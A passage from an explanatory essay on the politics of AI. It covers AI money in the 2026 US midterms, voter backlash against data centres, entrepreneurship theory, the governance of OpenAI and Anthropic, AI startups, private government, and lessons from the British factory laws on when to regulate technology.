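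The industry's attacks may have hurt Bores, but we can't tell from this race whether they decided it. Many people concluded that the industry's money had defeated him, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a candidate buried by it. But Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is nearly twice what the industry spent against him. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, for whom he had once worked.

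It did show that an entrepreneur can affect politics by losing. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. In October the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it. A count that left out failed entrepreneurs would miss these effects.

### Money and votes in November 2026

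Both networks got much of their money from people who build AI or invest in it. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, and the donors to Public First included Dario Amodei of Anthropic. One of the networks' main disagreements is whether a single federal law should override state laws, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains.

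For *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reviewed the federal records in late October and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. (The networks' own figures for that race are slightly higher.) Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge this was because the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said it was because money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

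The industry did well by the networks' own measure: 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, against 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. White's total combines the two industries, and the largest crypto committee alone spent $166 million, so the result is only weak evidence about AI money. The clearest AI case is South Carolina, where committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

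Winning candidates did not always agree with the network that backed them, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Still, a network that only wants to stop a law can succeed despite some setbacks like this. A federal AI law has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and escape a presidential veto. The companies in Wilson's table can block it at any one of these points, so the entrepreneur has to win at all of them.

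The clearest sign of what voters wanted came from local ballots. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters in 41 places decided on measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won in all but one, Harwood in North Dakota. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Other counts differ slightly because they include different kinds of measure. The measures concerned only data centres, so the results are easier to interpret than a vote for a candidate. However, the places that voted are not a representative sample of the country, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote when many of its residents are already angry.

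Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats also won control of Congress. Several had campaigned against data centres. In Texas and Georgia, Democrats who had promised a moratorium won governorships that their party had not held for decades (The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). It is hard to know how much the promise helped, because Democrats were gaining almost everywhere. Greg Abbott, the defeated governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data centre permits as opinion turned. Voters may not have believed him, or they might have voted against any Republican that year.

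### Low priority, high volatility

Polls taken around the election seem to contradict one another. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a *Newsweek* event that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%. Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap. A voter asked about data centres may call them a major factor and still name prices when asked what mattered most. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) cites a Fox News poll that let people answer in their own words, in which at most 1% named AI first.

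Politicians have room to ignore a low-priority issue, but its politics can still shift. Leicht, writing before the midterms, warned that no majority is permanent and that an industry allied with one party will suffer when the other returns to power. He thinks an accident could turn opinion quickly, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. In a second essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects the issue to become far more prominent once human-level AI is widely used, and governments to then consider drastic measures, some wise and some disastrous. Abbott's reversal on permits suggests that politicians can already move fast when they are frightened.

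Free Systems is more exact and predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and people blame AI for it, though the newsletter calls the number arbitrary. The forecast rests on estimates that an extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Those estimates come from times when jobs and growth mostly fell together, and nobody has measured how voters react when jobs disappear in a booming economy. The forecast also depends on what counts as a backlash. Free Systems defines it as concrete demands for punitive policies. A ban on data centres arguably qualifies, though the newsletter notes that some of that opposition may have more to do with not wanting a data centre nearby than with AI.

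Parliamentary speeches give some idea of which proposals would be ready if an opportunity for reform arose. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to label each by its diagnosis and proposed response. The model's judgments of relevance matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Even in 2026, speeches connecting AI with work made up less than 1% of the total.

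Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about promoting AI through investment and support for adoption, 21.8% were about regulation and 20.6% were about training. Compensation for people who lose out, including unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income, accounted for 2.3%. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the losers from AI may not yet be numerous or settled enough for parties to organise around them.

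The parties differed mainly in how they described the problem. Radical-left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear diagnosis, while parties of the right, including the radical right, spoke of opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Social democrats, whose parties have historically represented organised labour, were evenly divided. Opposition parties leaned more towards threat and regulation than parties in government did, which fits De Vries and Hobolt's account. The radical right fits it less well, because earlier research links workers' exposure to automation with support for these parties, yet their speakers have not taken up fear of AI as a cause. Chueri and Törnberg point out that this could change once people can see the job losses, and that speeches are not the same as laws.

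### When anger finds the wrong target

A political entrepreneur can do every part of the job well and still leave people worse off. Leicht worries that if fear of AI produces no movement of its own, others will turn it against scapegoats and use it to promote demands that have little to do with AI. This is a real danger because, in Kingdon's account, governments choose from the proposals at hand when a policy window opens, and a bad but well-promoted proposal may be the only one available.

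Pressure from a demagogue can end well. Free Systems includes Huey Long, the Louisiana senator who promised to confiscate great fortunes, among the threats that pushed Franklin Roosevelt towards the New Deal. Roosevelt had advisers who could turn the pressure into workable laws.

In the 1870s, a depression threw thousands of people in San Francisco out of work, and many of them blamed the railway companies, with some reason. In 1877 Denis Kearney, an Irish immigrant with a small carting business, began to address crowds on the empty lots near City Hall. He attacked the rich, but he ended his speeches with the slogan "the Chinese must go", which directed unemployed workers' anger at people who lived nearby and could not vote. Within about a year his new Workingmen's Party held roughly a third of the seats at the convention that rewrote California's constitution. Politicians in both large parties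 took up the demand, and in 1882 Congress banned the immigration of Chinese labourers.

Kearney was not the first to demand the ban, and it might have passed without him. The ban's effects are clearer than his role in passing it. Joe Long, Carlo Medici, Nancy Qian and Marco Tabellini (2024) compared places that had more Chinese residents before the ban with places that had fewer. In the places that had more, manufacturing output fell, and so did the number and quality of jobs held by white workers, whom the law was supposed to help. They estimate that the ban slowed growth in the western states until at least 1940. Congress repealed it in 1943.

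## Founders and new companies

Kearney and Wiener both needed votes, but a founder at first needs only customers, and can change how people in a city live before any parliament has discussed the change.

A New York City commission used to decide who could drive a taxi and what a ride cost. Uber let people order a car by phone, which soon became the default for many riders. Samuel Hammond, an economist, writes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that taxis' share of trips in the city fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Riders and drivers then had an interest in keeping Uber. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a limit on its growth in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" setting to its app that showed the long waits it predicted under the limit. Customers complained to the city, and he dropped the plan. Uber also made rules that no public body had adopted,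 such as removing drivers from the app if their passengers rated them too low.

Companies pay a great deal to be the default. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine on Apple's devices, according to court records. Companies that supply AI assistants will choose many more defaults. If 100 million people let an assistant handle their money and nine in ten never open the settings, whoever writes the default savings plan chooses how 90 million people save.

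### Where talent goes

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1912 that entrepreneurs carry out "new combinations", of which he listed five kinds: a new product, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new way of organising an industry, such as creating or breaking up a monopoly. A founder who builds the first system that can run a whole office, and ruins the firms that used to do the work, fits this account. Israel Kirzner's *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973) instead describes the entrepreneur as someone who notices a profit that others have missed. Such a founder might notice that clinics pay 20 times what a transcript costs to produce with a model, and sell transcripts at half the usual price until competitors push the price down further.

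Unlike both of these accounts, William Baumol's does not assume that founders are useful. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, defines entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige, whether or not anyone else gains. He argues that the rules that determine which activities are rewarded, including unwritten rules about what earns respect, differ greatly between times and places. In his view, entrepreneurs go where the rewards are, and their choices affect how much a society invents and how widely its inventions spread. *The substance of entrepreneurship and the entrepreneurship of substances* treats his account and Kirzner's as complementary, since Baumol explains how entrepreneurs upset an economy and Kirzner explains how they bring it back towards balance.

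In ancient Rome a man from a good family could respectably grow rich from land, lending or public office. Cicero, who was considered an honest governor, made 2.2 million sesterces from his term in Cilicia, more than three times what he thought a year of luxury cost. Trade and manufacturing brought money but little honour, and freed slaves did much of this work. Engineers in Alexandria built a working steam engine, which opened and closed the doors of a temple. The Romans had the water mill from the first century BC but made little use of it for about three hundred years.

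Imperial China gave its highest rewards to people who passed the state examinations, a few hundred every three years under the Song dynasty. Successful merchants spent their profits preparing their sons for the examinations, partly because the emperor could confiscate visible wealth. In early medieval Europe, ambitious men took land and castles from one another. They innovated constantly, with stirrups, round towers and crossbows, but barons gained only what others lost, and the fighting also destroyed wealth.

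By the end of the eleventh century many towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes, and the church and the monarchs were starting to restrain private war. Water mills spread across France and southern England, where they sawed timber, hammered metal and worked the bellows of furnaces. Paris had 68 of them on less than a mile of the Seine by the early fourteenth century. Some founders were evidently both productive and unproductive, building mills while using the courts against competitors. Cistercian monks, among the keenest mill builders, sought legal orders to stop their neighbours from grinding grain with animals.

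Baumol presents these cases as suggestive. He relies on historians, many of whose conclusions are disputed, and grants that plague, war and climate also mattered. Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, compared American states and found that those with better institutions had more venture capital and patents and fewer lobbying organisations. That fits the theory, though rich and inventive states may also find it easier to keep good institutions.

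Baumol's categories fit AI ventures fairly well. Insilico Medicine, founded in 2014, used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug against it. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial was small, but if the result holds up, the venture is productive. Baumol's destructive category would include an extortion scheme that Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which one criminal used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

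A founder could also use AI for an unproductive venture, one that makes money without producing anything. Suppose a model searches shop websites for trivial breaches of the law and sends each owner a demand for 3,000. Fighting the claim would cost 10,000, so one owner in ten pays, and each letter brings in 300 on average. Nobody would have sent these letters when each took 500 worth of a lawyer's time. A model can write one for 5, so 10,000 letters would earn the founder almost 3 million.

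In this example, AI changed what the existing rules reward, a possibility that Baumol's emphasis on rules makes easy to miss. His remedy of changing the rules still works. If a claimant had to deposit 400 with a court and lost it when the claim was trivial, the claimant would lose about 100 per letter on average. Baumol thinks a government can make this sort of change far more easily than it can make founders less greedy.

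A founder who breaks a bad rule is harder to classify. Uber ignored the taxi laws in many cities. If those laws mostly protected licence holders from competition, breaking them made passengers better off. If they protected drivers from working long hours for very little, part of Uber's profit was a transfer from the drivers. People have to agree on what the law was good for before they can apply Baumol's categories.

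### How much depends on the founder

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied what happens to new companies when a founder dies, much as Jones and Olken did for national leaders. Their data, described in Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, cover 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015. They defined a founder as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at the start, and found about 1,500 founder deaths. *Do entrepreneurs matter?* (2015), an earlier and smaller version of the study, describes their method. They matched each firm that lost its founder with a similar firm that started in the same year and did not lose its founder, then compared how the two firms' results changed after the death. The two groups had performed alike until then, so it is unlikely that failing businesses caused the deaths.

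When a founder died, small firms often closed. Larger ones mostly survived, but their sales fell by about 60% on average, according to *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022). In the earlier data, firms showed no sign of recovery four or five years after the death. The sudden loss of any chief executive might have this effect, so Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had not. The founders' deaths did much more damage. A founder's death had a weaker effect if the founder had only put in money.

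These are mostly small firms, so the result may not apply to very large companies. Becker and Hvide mention older research on 53 large American companies whose share prices fell on average when a senior executive died, but rose when the person who died was a chief executive who had founded the company. Investors apparently thought some founders had stayed too long. Neither finding shows that society would have looked different without the founder, because competitors may have served the customers the firm lost.

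Founders also have a lasting influence on their organisations. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked a founder of each company how he had originally meant to attract, select and manage staff, and asked the current chief executive how the company approached this now. From the answers they identified five common models. A "commitment" company, for example, hired people who fitted in and kept them through a sense of belonging, while an "autocracy" paid people for their work and supervised them closely.

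The answers matched at 94 of 156 companies, or 60%. That may overstate how long founders' ideas last, since 48 of the 94 fitted none of the five models at either date. Of the 86 companies that began with one of the five, 46 still had it. Companies that had changed their model were about three times as likely to fail afterwards, other things equal, whereas bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to survival. One reason is that changing the model increased staff turnover, as Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains*, part of the same project. Some companies may have changed because they were already heading for trouble, which would exaggerate the danger of changing. Founders may also have misremembered their early plans.

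De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, followed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The founders' values lasted, but their function changed as staff and new managers adapted them. This resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, and it suggests that a founder who writes down a noble purpose has limited control over how people later use it.

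### Purposes under competition

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders wanted it to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss him, the staff and Microsoft had enough power in practice to reverse its decision.

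In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares, and the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI said it was restructuring because it needed far more capital than its founders had expected and investors wanted ordinary shares.

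Critics, including former employees, objected that OpenAI was handing investors profits it had promised to humanity. How much the public lost depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. If it turns out to be an ordinary successful company, profits might never have reached the caps, and the charity's 26% of the shares is worth more than a right to profits above them. If AI replaces most labour, the case for which the founders designed the caps, profits could go far beyond them, and the old arrangement would have sent most of that money to the charity.

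Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They worried that this legal form was too weak, because it lets directors consider the public interest but leaves shareholders to choose the directors. So in 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Critics point out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. No one knows whether trustees would dismiss a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within days after staff and investors objected.

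The Trust was already in place when Anthropic removed its best-known safety commitment. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the next level of capability. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and it promised regular public reports on risk instead. The newsletter *Transformer* titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses", and critics concluded that a company keeps a voluntary promise only while it is easy to keep.

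Anthropic's argument resembles a farmer's reason for not cleaning the channel alone, and it may be correct. Amodei's later call for all laboratories to slow down together is consistent with it. But competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause that lapses when competitors are close will lapse when people most want it to hold. The critics and the company can both be right, because competition may have made the pledge unwise to keep and also shown that it should never have reassured anyone.

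The non-profit's control of OpenAI was the commitment that held up best, and it survived in 2025 partly because two public officials could have gone to court over it. Anthropic could change its own policy without outside approval. We would expect this from Acemoglu and colleagues' account of promises, though three decisions at two companies are weak evidence.

### Starting a company with AI

AI has made it cheaper to start some kinds of company, but the effect on the number of companies is hard to see. According to the US Census Bureau, Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023. Most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and most applicants never hire anyone. Team size is somewhat better evidence. Carta, which keeps share registers for American startups, found that the proportion of startups with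 a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44, which builds software from a written description, and sold it in June 2025 for about $80 million, when it was six months old and had eight employees. Such stories are easy to find because journalists like them, but they are weak evidence of how new companies usually do.

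Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, have much better data on software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

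Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI work is a poor substitute for missing human work. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose a release depends equally on AI's work A and human work H, so that output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where the exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. This limit would disappear if AI learned to do the human part too, so the finding is a poor guide to a world where AI replaces human labour.

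The usage figure may stay flat for longer, because founders still have to find customers, and those customers have no more hours in the day than before. If ten times as many people can build an app, each may find it harder to get anyone to notice theirs.

New companies also depend on suppliers that may compete with them. Cursor, whose editor helps programmers write code with AI, grew quickly while paying larger companies for access to their models. SpaceX, which sells its own models, then bought Cursor, and OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had an obvious reason not to help a rival, but a founder whose company has no such owner could also lose access if her supplier came to see her as a competitor.

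### Companies meant to improve the transition

Some founders want to build products that make the transition go better. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives an unusually full list of what such founders might build. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies that earn their income from AI will lose their reason to invest in people. They want technology that keeps people useful for longer, spreads ownership of AI, and protects against its misuse so that governments have less reason to centralise it.

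In 2025 Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs to build personal AI models that learn from a user's knowledge and stay under the user's control. In their essays they imagine an economy in which each person earns income from an agent that relies on their judgement. A midwife might rent out a model trained on her knowledge of difficult births. This would help her only while hospitals could not get the same knowledge more cheaply elsewhere, and a competitor might train its own model on her model's answers. Drago and Laine accept that human augmentation is not a permanent fix. When they wrote, they expected it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably do tasks that take a person a month. AI has improved faster since then, so founders probably have less time than they hoped.

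The Intelligence Curse also mentions Prime Intellect, which lets scattered groups train a model together. In 2024 it coordinated the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents. This showed that the method could work, but the model was far smaller than the leading ones of the time, so it posed little competitive threat to the laboratories building those.

World, a company that Altman helped to found, scans people's irises and gives each person digital proof that they are a distinct human. A country that pays a dividend would need a way to stop people from collecting it more than once, and the essays suggest using proofs like these. But Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting scans in 2024, because of complaints about children's data and about people who could not withdraw their consent. If the proof became necessary for banking or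 benefits, a private company would in effect decide who counts as a person online. The public would then need some control over World, even if its aim is sincere.

### Private government

In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond expects companies to take over many functions of government. He starts from the idea that institutions reflect the costs of finding information, striking bargains and enforcing them. A city sends an inspector to a restaurant once a year because constant inspection would cost too much. If cameras and an AI model could check the kitchen every hour, an insurer could refuse to cover dirty restaurants, and diners might trust the insurer more than the city. Government agencies, slowed by courts, procurement rules and old software, would keep their formal powers but use them less and less.

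He gives airports as an early example, where people accept searches and face scanners because they chose to enter. He thinks private organisations can be easier to trust than governments, because contracts bind them and they have competitors and reputations to worry about. In his scenario, private arbitrators with AI judges handle more and more disputes by the mid-2030s, neighbourhoods buy their own drones a few years later, and after 2040 many cities turn themselves into company towns. This is his forecast if the US government barely adapts. He would prefer a government that changes along with AI, under constraints.

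His own example is less one-sided than he suggests. New York never stopped licensing Uber's drivers. In 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars after all, and then set minimum pay for drivers. Uber took most of the taxis' customers, but the commission came to regulate ride-hailing too.

Hammond says that people who dislike a private organisation's rules can "always move, quit, or leave". That is good enough for a gym. But if moving to another private city costs a family 2,000 and the owner of their current city raises their fees by 50 a month, a family that expects to stay three more years would pay the extra 1,800 rather than move. Leaving becomes even harder if only one city will accept the family, or if every city offers the same terms. In the later part of Hammond's scenario, few people travel outside city limits unless they can afford private security, so the poor lose the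 option of leaving, which is their main protection against a bad landlord.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would also have complained most effectively. When they go, those who remain have less chance of getting anything improved.

Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government without moving house. Hammond counts it as an advantage that companies need not respect people's rights in the way governments must. That may be an advantage when a company manages an airport queue, but if a company runs the police and the courts, a resident with a complaint against it has to take that complaint to the company itself. Competition would give her some protection while she had money to spend, because the city would lose her fees if she left. If labour-replacing AI ended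 her wages, that protection would depend on her having a dividend or some other income that the city's owner did not control.

George Pullman built a company town near Chicago for the workers who made his railway carriages, and many visitors admired it. In the depression of 1893 and 1894 he cut wages but not rents. His workers went on strike, and railwaymen across the country refused to handle his carriages until federal troops broke the strike. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses. The residents owed this outcome to a public court, and they had drawn national attention because they and their allies could stop the trains.

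## Legislation as a result and a cause of social change

The Illinois Supreme Court found that the charter of Pullman's company covered making railway carriages but not owning a town. It did not call the town unjust. The company existed only because the law allowed it to, so a court could hold it to the law's terms.

A statute usually records a victory that some coalition has already won. It can also give people money, jobs or legal standing, which changes who is likely to win the next dispute.

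### What a law can do

A law can forbid or require conduct, as a speed limit does. It can move money, through a tax or a pension. It can create an office, such as an inspectorate, or a legal person, such as a company, that can own property and go to court. It can also signal what a society regards as acceptable. The economist Patricia Funk (2007) found this signalling effect in Swiss cantons that fined people about a franc for not voting. Turnout fell when cantons abolished the fine, even though it was so small that hardly anyone can have been voting just to avoid it.

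Laws that transfer money or create offices tend to last longer than bans. Pensioners notice when a payment stops, and inspectors have careers that depend on the inspectorate. A ban by itself pays nobody, so few people may notice if officials stop enforcing it. The political scientist Paul Pierson found in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both cut social programmes much less than they had hoped, largely because so many people relied on them.

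Thatcher did better with a law that created new beneficiaries. The Housing Act 1980 gave council tenants the right to buy their homes at a discount, and more than a million did so within about ten years. The Labour Party had opposed the sales but stopped promising to end them once doing so would have antagonized so many homeowners. A country that gave its citizens shares in AI companies might also create voters who would defend the policy, as long as they kept their shares.

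Legislatures can also abolish the offices they create. At the end of 1984, Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American air fares for about forty years. One of the board's own chairmen, the economist Alfred Kahn, had led the move to deregulate.

### The British factory laws

In 1802 Parliament limited pauper apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours' work a day. It left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, who rarely inspected the mills. Owners were also moving to steam-powered mills in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents and whom the law did not protect.

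Robert Owen managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland. He stopped hiring children under ten, shortened the working day and still made good profits. In 1815 he drafted a bill that would have applied similar rules to every textile mill and paid inspectors to enforce them. Other owners fought it for four years. The Act that passed in 1819 covered only cotton, let children start at nine and work twelve hours, and left out the inspectors. Owen had shown that a mill owner could treat children better and stay in business, but his competitors had no need to copy him.

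The campaign grew much larger after 1830, when Richard Oastler, a Tory land steward who opposed colonial slavery, learned how long children worked in the mills near his home. He described their hours in a letter to the *Leeds Mercury* titled "Yorkshire Slavery". Mill workers had already formed committees to demand shorter hours, and Oastler helped turn them into a mass movement for a ten-hour day. Many of the workers hoped that a limit for children would also shorten the adults' day, because the machines could not run without both children and adults.

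Lord Ashley, an evangelical aristocrat, took up the cause in Parliament in 1833. The government pre-empted his bill with its own, which banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and provided for four inspectors with the power to enter any mill. Campaigners disliked it because owners could use children in shifts and keep adults at work as long as before.

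The four inspectors appointed under the 1833 Act could not watch several thousand mills. Parents and owners lied about children's ages, and some of the magistrates who heard the cases were mill owners themselves. But the inspectors reported regularly on what they saw, so Parliament no longer depended on campaigners and owners for its facts. Some of them also argued for the next law, including Leonard Horner, who served for more than twenty-five years and pressed repeatedly for stronger rules. That law, passed in 1844, required owners to fence dangerous machinery and extended the twelve-hour limit to women.

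Parliament passed the ten-hour day for women and teenagers in 1847. It helped the campaigners that many landowners were angry with the manufacturers over the repeal of the Corn Laws a year earlier, and that a slump had already put many mills on short time. Ashley was out of Parliament by then, so John Fielden, himself a cotton manufacturer, carried the bill. Owners soon got around the limit by working people in relays, and in 1850 Parliament accepted a slightly longer day in return for fixed hours that inspectors could check.

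Much educated opinion changed only after the law did. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior calculated that a mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, and concluded that a shorter day would ruin the industry. But the cotton industry kept growing after the law passed, and in 1860 two politicians who had opposed the ten-hour day, John Roebuck and Sir James Graham, told the Commons they had been wrong.

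The effect of the laws themselves is harder to measure. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli (1980) argued that better machines and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the 1833 Act sped up the decline. The laws also did little for pay. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On these figures, the ratio of wages to output per worker fell by about 23% between 1780 and 1840, and in 1900 it was still about 10% below its 1780 level.

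Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the new technology, which made capital scarce and profitable. Owners reinvested their profits, and wages caught up only when there was enough capital to raise the demand for workers. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, find faster wage growth in the early period, so the length of the pause is disputed.

The comparison with labour-replacing AI is weakest for this recovery. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) writes the output of an industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Labour is the scarce ingredient, so better technology and more capital raise wages. With AGI and equally capable robots, output becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. No employer will then pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to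 have a machine do it, so wages fall as machines become cheaper. Under those assumptions, a second Engels' pause would not end by itself.

A limit on hours would also do little for people nobody wants to hire. The mill workers were in a better position. Most had no vote in 1847, but the mills could not run without them, and five years earlier they had stopped work across much of northern England.

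### Too early or too late

Parliament took 45 years to get from the first factory law to the ten-hour day. Acting sooner is difficult because, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a government can change a new technology's course cheaply but does not yet know what harm to prevent. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads.

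Suppose the right rule on AI would benefit a country by 10 units a year and a wrong one would harm it by 5 (the figures are invented). If parliament acts now, it has a 40% chance of choosing the right rule and will be stuck with its choice for ten years. Acting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50, or 10. If parliament waits five years, it will know the right rule, but the industry will have grown and the rule will have only a 30% chance of passing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 50, or 15, over the same ten years.

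A rule that expires after five years does better than either. The first five years are worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25, or 5. The next five are worth 15, even if the industry can block a renewal as easily as a new law, for a total of 20. Collingridge similarly advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. The total would change if a single early mistake or five years without a rule could do permanent damage.

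In the interview *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, published by 80000_Hours (2025), Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for waiting to regulate AI. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within twenty years, and he objects to early rules because "regulation invites path dependency". He worries that one AI company could become worth $50 trillion. Models that anyone can download and run might prevent this by spreading the technology widely, and strict rules might eliminate them. But such models might also turn out to be terrible, and Ball says nobody knows enough yet to be sure. He also expects trade groups to capture a central regulator and use it to protect their members' jobs, and he thinks AGI may allow better kinds of government than the one that would write the rules.

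Ball makes exceptions for threats that people already understand well, including biological and cyber attacks. He supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they would help in almost any future. He opposed California's 2024 safety bill but supported its narrower successor a year later, partly because AI models had become much more capable by then.

But waiting also makes existing arrangements harder to change. Without a new law, the current rules on property, contracts and companies determine who owns AI and what the owners may do with it. If one company became worth $50 trillion, as Ball fears, a parliament that had waited until then would have to legislate against the company's wishes. The law on internet companies gives some support to both sides. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Politicians of both parties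 later wanted to change this, but by then some of the richest companies in the world depended on it. The early rule lasted, as Ball would predict, and it lasted partly because it had allowed an industry to grow that would defend it.

Ball's argument is most convincing against laws that set up a licensing office or ban a whole method of building AI, because these would create groups with an interest in keeping them before anyone knew whether the laws were worth keeping. It is weak against a duty to report accidents, which Ball accepts and which would give later legislators knowledge that early ones lack. The argument is harder to judge for laws on ownership, because that knowledge may come late, and by then the people who gain from delay could be very powerful.

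### AI law in December 2026

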